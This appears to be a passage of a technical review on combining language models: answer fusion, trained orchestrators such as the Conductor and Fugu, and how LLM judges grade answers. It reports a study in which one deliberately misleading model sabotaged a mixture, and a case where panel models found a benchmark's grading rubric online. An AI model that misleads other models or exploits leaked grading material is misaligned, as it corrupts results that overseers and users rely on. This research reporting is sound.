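The coefficients for quality and diversity are both positive on every benchmark, so diversity helps if quality stays the same. But a combination that loses one standard deviation of quality needs more than three standard deviations of diversity to make up for it on CRUX, and about 1.4 on MMLU. These ratios depend on the models available. On CRUX, the best of the three models was right on 50% of problems and the worst on 28%, so mixing them lowered quality a lot. Mixing models of similar strength would lower it much less.

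### When a mixture still wins

Mixing is therefore most likely to beat the best single model when no model is clearly better than the rest. Li and colleagues tested a case where each model was best at a different task. Taking all six drafts from the right specialist for each task gave an average accuracy of 62.7% across the three benchmarks, while the best of 13 mixtures reached 60.0%. But choosing the specialist requires a router to identify the task, and it can make mistakes. When one model was used for every task, six drafts from the coding model averaged 59.7%. Two of the 13 mixtures beat that by 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points, differences small enough to be luck.

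The gain was clearer when a second model of similar strength was added after the first had produced many drafts. Qwen2-7B had already written 30 drafts for each MMLU question, and more of its own were probably adding little new. Adding Llama-3.1-8B, which was about as accurate, raised accuracy by around 2%. Adding the coding model, which was about 5% weaker on MMLU, lowered it by more than 1.5%. However, adding a model of similar strength does not always help. With only six drafts in total, three from each of the two similar models gave 70.7%, while six from Llama gave 71.3%.

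The kind of task matters too. In *Balancing Act*, Abdulaal, Jin and colleagues (2025) removed the two drafts that differed most from the others before merging the rest. This raised accuracy on MATH from 55.2% to 56.4% but lowered the AlpacaEval score from 59.5% to 58.7%. A likely reason is that a mathematics problem has one right answer, so an unusual draft is probably wrong. The tenant's letter could be good in many ways, so an unusual draft might include a useful point the others missed.

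Without this filter, the mixture beat all six of its members on all seven benchmarks that Abdulaal and colleagues tested. On MATH it was almost 5 points ahead of the best member, although most of the other members were far weaker. The lead was under a point on three of the other four benchmarks with answer keys. The comparison used each member's ordinary score, so it doesn't show whether the best member would have done as well with six drafts of its own and an aggregator.

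### What the AlpacaEval scores measure

AlpacaEval has no answer key. A judge based on GPT-4 compares each tested answer with one that GPT-4 wrote, and the score is how often the judge prefers the tested answer, corrected for length. A score of 65.1% therefore reflects one judge's preferences and does not directly measure how many answers were correct.

Judges tend to favour long answers, and correcting for length can reverse the order of two systems. Before the correction, WizardLM alone scored 62.3% and the three-layer mixture scored 59.8%. The correction lowers WizardLM's score by 11 points and raises the mixture's by 5, putting the mixture ahead.

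Li and colleagues also report a score of 76.7% for a fine-tuned model with only 9 billion parameters, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. Fine-tuning probably brought the small model's answers closer to what this judge prefers, since a model of that size is unlikely to be more capable than GPT-4o in general. The results on MMLU, CRUX and MATH are better evidence in the dispute over diversity because answers are marked against a fixed key. The single best model also does better in most of these cases, though by less than the headline figure.

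### One misleading proposer

A bad model can do more damage in a mixture, where its draft can mislead the aggregator and the models in intermediate layers, than in a seven-model vote, where it controls only one vote. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) reports that when one model in a mixture of seven deliberately gave misleading answers, the AlpacaEval score fell from 49.2% to 37.9%, which wiped out the benefit of mixing.

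The harm was much greater when the aggregator had no way to check the drafts. In one reading test where the aggregator could not see the text and each proposer saw only part of it, a single misleading model cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. Larger aggregators were harder to mislead but still lost accuracy. Wolf and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance with several defences that need no labelled data.

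### Products that fuse answers

OpenRouter, which sells access to many models through one interface, released Fusion in June 2026. Fusion sends a prompt to a panel of models, which answer in parallel and can each search the web. An analyst model compares the answers and lists points of agreement, contradictions, points that only one model raised and points that none of them covered. The model that the user called then writes the final answer from this analysis. OpenRouter distinguishes this from a majority vote because a point that only one model raised can still reach the final answer.

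*Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, the company's announcement by Brian Thomas, reports results on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer for each panel below.

| Arrangement | DRACO score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0% |
| Opus 4.8 and a second run of itself | 65.5% |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 67.6% |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% |

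Fusing Opus with GPT-5.5 scored 8.8 points higher than Opus alone, and fusing Opus with itself scored 6.7 points higher. Self-fusion therefore gave about three quarters of the improvement, nearly the same share as in the older tests with Qwen. The other 2.1 points are some evidence that mixing two models of similar strength helps. But Thomas gives no score for GPT-5.5 fused with itself, and GPT-5.5 alone was slightly better than Opus alone.

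Adding a weaker third model made little difference in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026). In an earlier version of the announcement, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 43.5% alone, to a panel of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 changed the total score from 66.0% to 65.9%. The panel gained 2.4 points on academic tasks and lost 2.7 on general knowledge. In the later test, adding Gemini raised the score by 0.7 points. Differences this small on 100 tasks may well be noise.

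These are the seller's own tests, and they too depend on a model judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each answer against a rubric of about 39 weighted criteria. DRACO's developers found that changing the judge could shift scores by 10 to 25 points, although the ranking of systems stayed stable. Single models' scores also changed a lot between the two announcements (DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 40.6% to 60.3%), so it is unclear what score the panels had to beat. OpenRouter also had to block some web pages after its panel models found the grading rubric online.

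LiteLLM's *Model Fusion* reports a smaller test on computing tasks, where success doesn't depend on subjective judging. Fusion solved 14 of 21 tasks and a single model solved 9. Fusion solved six tasks that the single model didn't, including recovering a password and writing a compression program, but ran out of time on one that the single model solved. If fusion made no difference, a split at least as uneven as six to one would happen by chance about one time in eight.

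### The cost in calls and delay

OpenRouter's *Fusion* page lists the price of a request as the sum of every panel member's call plus the judge's. A panel of cheaper models can lower that price. Thomas reports that three low-cost models, with Opus 4.8 writing the final answer, scored 64.7% at half the cost of Claude Fable 5, which scored 65.3% alone. Fable 5's score covers only 93 of the 100 tasks, because its content filters blocked the rest.

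Fusion also often takes two to three times as long as an ordinary call. The panel members work in parallel, but the analyst can't start until the slowest of them finishes. In Mixture-of-Agents, each layer has to wait for the one before it, so the user sees nothing until the last layer starts writing. Adding a third layer to a two-layer setup improved the AlpacaEval score by about four points, but raised the cost of a query from 0.9 cents to 3.2 cents.

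These products therefore do not need to fuse every answer. OpenRouter lets the user's model call Fusion only when a question seems to justify it, such as a research question or one where a mistake would have serious consequences. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) announces a similar panel for the open-source vLLM Semantic Router and describes deciding when one model is enough as the hard part. This is again a routing problem, and the system has to solve it before it can check whether the models disagree.

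## Can a model be trained to coordinate other models?

Unlike fusion, which gives every model the same question, an orchestrator gives each worker model its own part of a task. It has to choose how to split the task, which worker does each part and what information each one receives. Developers often design such workflows by hand. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, most of whom work at the Japanese company Sakana AI, trained a model to design a new workflow for each question. This model, the Conductor, has seven billion parameters, and its workers include the much larger GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

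### One plan, from question to reward

The Conductor writes brief reasoning and then a plan of up to five steps, rather than answering the question directly. Each step has a subtask in plain language, a worker to carry it out and a list of the earlier outputs that the worker receives. In the main version, a worker receives either all the earlier outputs or none.

One programming problem asks for the fastest way to travel from city 1 to city N by company car and train. The Conductor wrote this plan:

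| Step | Worker | Subtask | Earlier outputs visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Understand the transport options and find a strategy for the shortest time | None |
| 2 | GPT-5 | Write the solution in Python, within the problem's constraints | All |

Gemini receives the question and the first subtask. GPT-5 then receives the second subtask, with Gemini's strategy as an earlier message in the conversation. The last worker's output is the final answer, which in this case is GPT-5's code.

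The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct, 0.5 if it is wrong, and 0 if the software cannot read the plan. Training changes the Conductor's weights but not the workers'.

The half point for a wrong answer matters mainly at the start of training. Suppose four plans for the same problem earn 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, where the last plan is unreadable. Under GRPO their advantages are +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51, so the update discourages the unreadable plan most. Once every plan is readable, the only rewards are 1 and 0.5, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0 would.

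### How the training worked

The training set had 960 problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and general reasoning. Each of the 200 GRPO iterations sampled 64 plans for each of four problems, which makes 51,200 plans. With only 800 draws from the set, the Conductor trained on each problem less than once on average. Training did not penalize drift from the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B.

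Two GPUs were enough to train the Conductor, but scoring a plan also required running its workers. Nielsen and colleagues limited each worker to 4,096 tokens per reply and set its reasoning to the minimum. They identified the workers only by number, so the Conductor had to learn from results what each one was good at.

The prompt included four example plans. Without them, the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell from 64.3% to 54.9%. Examples from the same kinds of task as the training problems gave a score of 58.3%, lower than examples from other kinds of task. Nielsen and colleagues think the Conductor could copy the familiar examples instead of exploring new plans.

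By the end of training, the Conductor adjusted its plans to the task. It typically used two steps for multiple-choice questions and three or four for programming. A common pattern was a planner followed by a coder, often with a checker. In other plans, two workers answered independently and a third combined their answers. Sometimes the Conductor asked Gemini to write subtasks for the other models instead of writing them itself.

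### Results and how the baselines were chosen

For the main results, the workers could reason at full length. Training did not include the last three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Conductor | Best single worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500, mathematics | 99.4 | 99.0 (GPT-5) |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 94.1 | 93.5 (GPT-5) |
| RLPR, general reasoning | 44.75 | 42.20 (GPT-5) |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 83.93 | 82.90 (GPT-5) |
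| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 93.3 | 90.8 (GPT-5) |
| BigCodeBench, programming | 37.86 | 37.51 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 87.5 | 84.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Average | 77.27 | 74.78 (GPT-5) |

The Conductor led on all seven benchmarks, but some of the leads are very small. Its 2.7-point lead on GPQA Diamond is about five of the 198 questions, and its lead on BigCodeBench is about half a problem. Simply sending each benchmark to its best worker would give an average of 75.82, which accounts for 1.04 points of the Conductor's 2.49-point average lead over GPT-5.

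Nielsen and colleagues used the highest score they could find for each worker among their own runs and public leaderboards, which favours the workers. But these are scores for a model working alone, whereas the Conductor used about three calls per question.

A second comparison comes closer to matching the number of calls. It used the same tight token limits as training and covered the four benchmarks that the training problems came from. The Conductor averaged 72.4%, compared with 64.1% for Gemini, the best single worker. Gemini reached 67.6% with five times the token limit, and GPT-5 reached 64.5% when it could revise its answer up to five times. Mixture-of-Agents scored 62.1%, though its randomly chosen aggregator probably lowered its score.

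On these four benchmarks, the Conductor leads the best single worker by 8.2 points under tight limits, but by only 1.1 points when the workers can reason at full length. The lead shrinks partly because scores near 99% leave little room to improve. It probably also shrinks because a model that can reason at length can do its own planning and checking, which leaves less for an orchestrator to add.

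Nielsen and colleagues also claim that all but one of the multi-model systems they compared cost more to run than the Conductor, but their price figures don't fully support this. The Conductor cost about 2.4 cents per question, half as much as Mixture-of-Agents, but a system called MASRouter cost only 1.3 cents. MASRouter was much less accurate, at 56.9%.

### What the training added

A strong model can also act as an orchestrator without being trained for the role. Nielsen and colleagues gave the Conductor's prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro and let it direct the three strongest workers. On GPQA Diamond, this setup scored 87.6%, about the same as the Conductor's 87.5%. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 70.3%, below both the Conductor's 83.9% and the 82.9% that GPT-5 scored alone.

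The untrained orchestrators relied on wrong assumptions about the workers. For example, they didn't account for Claude Sonnet 4 being weaker than GPT-5 at competitive programming. GPT-5 did even worse as orchestrator when it could use all seven workers, scoring 50.9% on LiveCodeBench. It sometimes assigned the final check to a small open model, which often broke the required format. The Conductor therefore probably learned, in large part, which worker to use for which job.

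With GPT-5 as its only worker, the Conductor still scored 93.3% on AIME, but its score of 82.6% on GPQA Diamond was almost the same as GPT-5's alone, so the gain on GPQA depended on having other models in the pool. The Conductor's written subtasks helped mainly with programming. When every worker was instead told to solve the user's question, the LiveCodeBench score fell from 64.3% to 58.6%, while scores on the other three training benchmarks fell by less than a point each.

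### TRINITY and Fugu

Sakana AI also developed TRINITY, a small coordinator that selects a model and gives it one of several roles. Unlike the Conductor, which writes its own instructions, TRINITY chooses from a fixed set of options. An evolutionary method trains the coordinator by creating many slightly different versions of its parameters, running each on the tasks, and averaging the most successful ones to start the next round.

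These two systems led to Fugu and Fugu-Ultra, which Sakana AI released in June 2026. The launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, presents them as a way to use many companies' models through one interface and as protection if one supplier cuts off access.

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes Fugu, which builds on TRINITY but drops its roles. A language model reads the query, and a small added layer turns the model's internal state into a score for each worker. The system can then pass the query to a worker without generating any text, so it adds little delay. Fugu is therefore a router, but it can choose a different worker at each turn of a long task.

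Its training has two stages. First, Sakana AI ran every worker several times on each problem and turned the average scores into target probabilities:

p(j) = exp(r̄ⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(r̄ₖ / τ)

Here r̄ⱼ is worker j's average score, the sum runs over all the workers, and τ controls how strongly the target favours the best one. If three workers average 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 and τ is 0.1, the targets are about 73%, 27% and 0.1%. Fugu learns from these targets that the second worker is nearly as good as the first, which a single "best worker" label would not show. The second stage uses TRINITY's evolutionary method on complete tasks, including coding sessions with many turns, with a reward of 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise.

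Fugu-Ultra is a scaled-up Conductor with the same reward rule and the same five-step limit. Its workers include Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and they can use software tools. A worker sees another worker's actions only if the plan allows it. Without this restriction, the first worker to act tends to set the direction for the rest, and the later workers add little.

In Sakana AI's own tests, Fugu-Ultra beat all three of these workers on seven of eleven benchmarks, tied with the best worker on one and scored below it on three. It led by 1.2 points on GPQA Diamond. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, it scored 73.7%, while the best worker, Opus 4.8, scored 69.2%. The simpler Fugu scored only 59.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, so always choosing Opus might have worked better there.

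These comparisons are also uneven because Sakana AI ran its own systems but took most of the workers' scores from their developers or from public leaderboards. For LiveCodeBench, Sakana AI changed the grading software so that it wouldn't reject valid programs, but the workers' scores came from an outside site that may not have made the same change. Some of Fugu-Ultra's 4.7-point lead on that benchmark could come from a difference in grading. Independent tests that run Fugu-Ultra and its workers under the same conditions would be better evidence.

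Sakana AI ran a few tests under matched conditions, with mixed results. In one, each system repeatedly adjusted the training of a small language model to lower its prediction error. Fugu-Ultra's average error over three runs was 0.9774 and the best single model's was 0.9781. The standard deviations were 0.0019 and 0.0011, so the difference could easily be chance. Fugu-Ultra had a clearer lead in a test on the reading order of 25 pages of classical Japanese letters, scoring 0.776 against 0.642.

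### Which step earned the reward?

A correct final answer doesn't show which worker or instruction made it correct. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. In the travel example, GPT-5 could ignore a bad strategy from Gemini and write correct code. The reward would then be 1, and training would make the Conductor more likely to choose Gemini as planner. If Gemini's strategy were good but GPT-5 made a coding mistake, training would make that choice less likely.

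These errors partly cancel out over many plans, but slowly. Suppose the code passes 70% of the time when Gemini plans and 60% of the time when Claude does. In a comparison of one run each, the plan with Gemini scores higher 28% of the time, the plan with Claude scores higher 18% of the time, and they tie in the other 54%. The ten-point difference would be twice its standard error only after about 180 runs of each. Real plans also differ in wording and number of steps, which makes the effect of any one choice harder to isolate.

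The evolutionary method avoids part of this problem because it scores each version of the coordinator by its average success, without dividing credit among steps. But it needs many complete runs to compare versions, so it is more practical when there are few parameters to tune. In Fugu, for example, training adjusts only the added layer and a small part of the language model.

*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead gives credit to individual decisions. In each round, its orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, called a milestone, plans the subtasks for it, assigns them to workers and reads the results before setting the next milestone. During training, the system goes back to one decision in a finished run, keeps everything before it, makes the decision again and runs the rest of the task from there. Because the alternatives share the same history, differences in their results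 cannot come from earlier steps.

Luck in the later steps still can, so the reward takes into account how many times each decision has been tested. If k of the n runs that follow a decision succeed, the reward is

P(ψ₁ > ψ₀), where ψ₁ ~ Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) and ψ₀ ~ Beta(1, n + 1)

The two Beta distributions describe how likely each success rate is given the results, assuming that all rates were equally likely beforehand. The reward is the probability that this decision's success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in n runs. One success in one run gives a reward of 0.83 and four in four give 0.996, whereas a plain average would give 1 in both cases. A decision with no successes always gets 0.5.

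This made a clear difference in tests with small workers:

| Task type | Accuracy with shared histories | Accuracy with independent runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 52.3% | 48.8% |
| Simulated household and shopping tasks | 66.5% | 62.3% |
| Research questions | 14.2% | 10.0% |

The version with shared histories also used fewer tokens on all three types of task. But it does not fully solve the credit problem, because one plan can assign work to several workers. If one worker causes the plan to fail, training penalizes the orchestrator equally for choosing the others.

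### When reinforcement learning adds little

The Conductor started reinforcement learning with only a few examples in its prompt, so its results don't show how much it could have learned by imitating good plans. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested both imitation and reinforcement learning on models that coordinate software tools such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce, rather than other language models. The researchers first trained five models to reproduce 3,000 reference workflows, then used GRPO for reinforcement learning.

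The AgentOrch benchmark has two main scores. Orchestration accuracy is based on both how closely a run matches the reference run and whether it made the right changes in the software. Final accuracy requires both the right changes and the right final output. The table gives the change in percentage points at each stage.

| Model | Orchestration accuracy, imitation | Orchestration accuracy, reinforcement learning | Final accuracy, reinforcement learning |
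| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +13.39 | −0.82 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | +11.71 | +1.70 | −0.07 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | +15.84 | +4.04 | +0.90 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +6.84 | −0.45 | −0.56 |
| Gemma-4-12B | +3.66 | +3.74 | +0.03 |

Reinforcement learning raised orchestration accuracy for three of the five models, but average final accuracy barely changed. The reward may be part of the reason, because it scored each workflow on how closely it matched the reference, without running it. A workflow with one wrong argument could score well and still fail, and a working one that differed from the reference could score badly. The Conductor's training ran every readable plan and checked the answer, so the AgentOrch result is not direct evidence against that method. The result does suggest that reinforcement learning won't necessarily improve an orchestrator that has already learned from good examples.

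AgentOrch also shows a weakness of the Conductor's approach of planning everything in advance. Every model tested did better when it chose each action after seeing the result of the last one. The gap was 41 points for the old GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.5 for Claude Opus 5 with reasoning. However, deciding step by step took about 23 times as many model calls in the three models for which calls were measured.

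The Conductor may suffer less from this weakness because its workers can interpret a vague instruction, whereas a software tool needs exact arguments. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version that can read the final answer and write a new plan. Under tight token limits, this version scored 40.0% on BigCodeBench, up from 37.8%, and 82.3% on GPQA Diamond, up from 81.3%, but its AIME score didn't change.

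### What a correctness reward leaves out

The Conductor gets the same reward for a correct answer whether it made one call or five. It still learned to use about three steps on average, possibly because each extra worker could spoil a correct answer. But the reward doesn't penalise useless steps that do no harm, or encourage choosing the cheaper of two equally good workers.

xRouter includes cost in its reward by subtracting it from the bonus for a correct answer. E3-Orch gives cost a separate reward, which compares a decision with alternatives that share its history.

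The system calculates the reward for token use in the same way as GRPO's advantages, except that using fewer tokens than average gives a positive reward. If three alternatives use 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, their rewards are about +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Another reward depends on whether the plan is well formed and can run. The system normalises the three rewards separately before taking their weighted sum, so that one with a large spread doesn't dominate the total.

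When the E3-Orch team removed the cost reward, token use rose by 24% to 82%, depending on the type of task, and accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.7 points. The cost reward therefore saved tokens without lowering accuracy in these tests. With the reward in place, the orchestrator still used the more expensive worker where it helped. During training, the cheaper worker's share of calls fell from 55% to 32% on simulated household tasks and rose from 59% to 75% on mathematics. These costs count only the workers' output tokens, not the orchestrator's.

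A reward for the final answer also doesn't measure what workers do along the way. An orchestrator could return the right confirmation message after sending the same email twice. AgentOrch checks for missing, duplicated and unintended changes, but this requires a reference run for every task and a simulated environment to inspect.

For tasks with no reference answer, such as the tenant's letter, the reward has to come from a judge. The judge's errors then make it harder to work out which step deserves the credit.

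## How does one model grade another's answer?

A judge produces a grade the same way it produces any other text. Software inserts the question and the answer into a fixed set of instructions, sends this prompt to the judge and extracts the grade from the reply.

### One grading call

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives its full template for scoring answers. The template would apply to the tenant's question about her deposit as follows.

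The template begins with instructions to score the reply with a whole number from 0 to 9. Under these instructions, the judge first considers whether the reply does precisely what the user asked, and then its helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and harmlessness. A reply should not contain more or less than the user asked for, and one written to trick the judge into a high score counts as very poor. The tenant's query comes next, followed by the policy's reply, with markers at the reply's start and end. The template ends with a request for the score alone, and the judge writes, say, 7.

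A reasoning judge analyzes the reply before scoring it. It might write that the letter correctly explains the rules on scuffed paint but doesn't give the landlord a deadline, and then give it a 7.

Small changes to a judge's instructions can have large effects. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a one-word change from strict to lenient wording turned Llama-3.1-8B from a judge that rejected too many programs into one that accepted far too many. Some developers define every point on the grading scale to leave less to interpretation. On the five-point scale in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), for example, 3 means a partially truthful answer with both correct and incorrect content, and 4 means a truthful answer with minor imprecision.

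### What the judge needs to see

The call can also include material to check the answer against. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of why this matters. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that the three passages it had retrieved didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

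Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested three judges on claims that should have followed from a source text. Without the source, the judges' balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7%, where 50% is chance. With the source, it rose to between 77.5% and 79.5%. Access to the source made much more difference than the choice of judge, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. In another test, the most relevant 11% of the source was almost as useful for finding errors as the whole text.

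A reference answer helps most when a question has only one right answer, because the judge then just has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a common version of this check. The judge compares the reference and the answer twice, swapping their order the second time, and each time gives 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for an exact one. The software divides each score by 4 and averages the results, so scores of 4 and 2 give 0.75.

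A judge that grades against a reference answer may fail a correct answer if the reference is incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that used references wrongly passed only 5 of 624 answers but wrongly failed 66, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. A judge may also ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the references with ones that conflicted with what the judges had learned in training, and the judges often did not grade by them.

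A reference answer can make grading worse when many different answers would be good. Kumar and colleagues had judges check news summaries against the original article, which made their complaints more precise. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. A sample letter might mislead a judge grading the tenant's letter in the same way, because a good reply could look different from the sample.

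### Scoring one answer or comparing two

A model can grade answers by scoring one at a time, called pointwise grading, or by picking the better of two, called pairwise grading. Liu and colleagues' pairwise template allows only two verdicts, "Output (a)" or "Output (b)". The template for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user queries, allows five, including a tie.

Pairwise grading needs many more calls to the judge than pointwise grading. Scoring n answers takes n calls, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2. That number doubles if the judge compares each pair in both orders to offset a bias toward one position. For eight answers, pointwise grading takes 8 calls and pairwise grading takes 28 or 56. Liu and colleagues found that training a policy with a pairwise judge took about six times as long on the same hardware.

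A strong judge may be more accurate when it compares two answers than when it scores each one separately. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested judges on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. GPT-4o picked the better answer 88.0% of the time with separate scores and 90.5% with comparisons. Smaller judges often did better with separate scores. On a second dataset, the seven-billion-parameter judge Prometheus 2 reached 81.6% with separate scores and 75.4% with comparisons. Wang and colleagues think a judge has to be fairly capable to make use of two answers at once.

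More recent results don't clearly favour either method. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference in how well the two agreed with people. Many of its judges gave every answer the same score, so comparing their scores always gave a tie. But when a model varied its scores, pointwise grading could do clearly better.

A judge's scores can contradict its direct comparisons. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes judges that give one answer the higher score but prefer the other when comparing the two directly. It also describes cycles, in which a judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. No set of scores can represent a cycle, so a training method that needs one number per answer has to discard some of the judge's verdicts.

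Part of the inconsistency comes from forcing a judge to choose between answers that are about equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 on a ten-point scale. It still picked winners when it compared the answers directly, but its choice often changed when the researchers repeated the comparison. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that close pairs account for much of the measured inconsistency but matter least for ranking models. Close pairs may matter more in reinforcement learning, where the answers in a group all come from the same policy and are often similar in quality.

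### Reading a finer score from the probabilities

Whole-number scores produce many ties, but a judge also assigns a probability to every score it could have written. Suppose a judge gives the scores 6, 7 and 8 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. It will most often write 7, but the expected score is

0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1

If the probabilities for a second reply are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, its most likely score is also 7, but its expected score is 7.3. The expected score is s = Σ x · p(x), where x runs over the possible scores and p(x) is the probability of each, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Liu and colleagues used this expected score as the reward for their policies because it distinguishes more finely between answers.

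A yes-or-no verdict can be turned into a score the same way. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, with the rest on other words, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

Wang and colleagues found that the expected score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Much of the advantage came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores were tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the expected score was right on 72% of those. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 35% and 69%.

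The method can fail without any visible error. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a judge that graded from 0 to 100 but wrote its scores one digit at a time. Software that read only the first token would have recorded a score of 85 as 8. A scale from 0 to 9 avoids this problem.

Some judges also put almost all the probability on one score, so the expected score is barely different from that score. A short explanation before the score can make this worse, because the score then follows the explanation's conclusion. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers without an explanation, its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72.7% to 79.3%. The judge can instead write several complete judgments and have their scores averaged, as Kenton and colleagues did with eight verdicts. The average then also reflects how much the reasoning varies between runs, but each extra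 judgment requires another call.

### How judges are made

The oldest of the designs in use is the reward model. Developers take a language model and replace its last layer, which normally produces token probabilities, with one that produces the score r. Training on preference data then lowers this loss for each pair of answers:

−log σ(r_better − r_worse)

Here σ is again the logistic function. If the better answer scores 2 and the worse one scores 1, the model assigns the correct preference a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. Only the difference between the scores affects the loss, so a score of 2 has no meaning by itself. A reward model is fast because it writes no text, but it gives no reasons that a developer could check.

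In 2023, two projects popularised using a general model as a judge with only a prompt. G-Eval gave GPT-4 a task and a criterion, such as the coherence of a summary, and had it write out evaluation steps before scoring. G-Eval used expected scores, but GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers estimated them from 20 sampled scores. MT-Bench used GPT-4 to grade chat assistants on 80 two-part questions, both by scoring single answers and by comparing answers. Its best-known result, cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), was that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat.

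Developers still use prompted judges widely, but they now put more material in the prompt. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), for example, tested an assistant that answers students' questions about policies. GPT-5.4 graded each answer from 0 to 2, and its prompt contained a rubric, three graded examples and the passages that the assistant had retrieved.

The newer approach is to train a reasoning judge. Liu and colleagues started with Qwen3 models of up to eight billion parameters and used a much larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge, whose scores they treated as correct. The gold judge graded about 164,000 answers and wrote out its reasoning for each. In the first stage of training, the small judge learned to reproduce both the reasoning and the score. In the second stage, it wrote its own reasoning, and GRPO rewarded it for matching the gold judge's score:

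r = (81 − (ŝ − s)²) / 81

Here s is the gold judge's score, ŝ is the small judge's score, and 81 is the largest possible squared error on a scale from 0 to 9. A verdict that isn't a valid score gets −1. If the gold judge gave 7, the possible rewards include these:

| Small judge's verdict | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| 7 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.40 |
| No valid score | −1.00 |

Like the Conductor's unreadable plans, an unreadable verdict has the largest effect on its group's update, so the update mostly teaches the judge to follow the format. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the share of badly formed outputs fell from 5–10% to under 1%, and that this drop accounted for most of the improvement in the second stage.

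The first stage helped the larger of two judges more. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the eight-billion-parameter judge scored 89.3 with both stages and 86.0 with reinforcement learning alone. For the four-billion-parameter judge, the scores were 85.9 and 85.1.

Longer reasoning also helped. Judges trained on short, medium and long reasoning wrote about 43, 200 and 980 tokens per verdict, and their agreement was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively. Wang and colleagues found that explanations can hurt, but their judges wrote only brief explanations and had no training of this kind, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

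After training, a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave only a score reached 87.8, close to the best reasoning judge, but the two kinds of judge had very different effects on the policies they trained. All these figures measure how closely a small judge matches gpt-oss-120b, so a judge that had also learned gpt-oss-120b's mistakes would score higher.

### How rubrics are written

For the tenant's letter, a rubric might give 5 points for explaining that a landlord generally can't charge for ordinary wear, 3 for asking for the deposit by a stated date and 2 for a polite tone. A polite letter that explains the rule on wear but doesn't ask for the deposit by a stated date gets 7 out of 10.

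A criterion is easy to check when it concerns one thing, the judge can point to the words that meet it, and it includes any facts the judge needs. "States a date for repayment" meets these conditions, while "is legally sound and persuasive" combines two questions and leaves the judge to work out the law. "Has a polite tone" is somewhere in between, because two careful readers could disagree about it.

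Some evidence suggests that asking a judge narrow questions helps. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* compared rules for deciding which of a model's answers to trust, in 48 combinations. When a DeepSeek judge scored the answers out of five, its systematic error worked against the difference that human graders found in 29 of the 48 combinations. When the judge only named the type of error and a fixed table supplied the score, this happened in 4. Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and required the judge to cite one for each complaint, which reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

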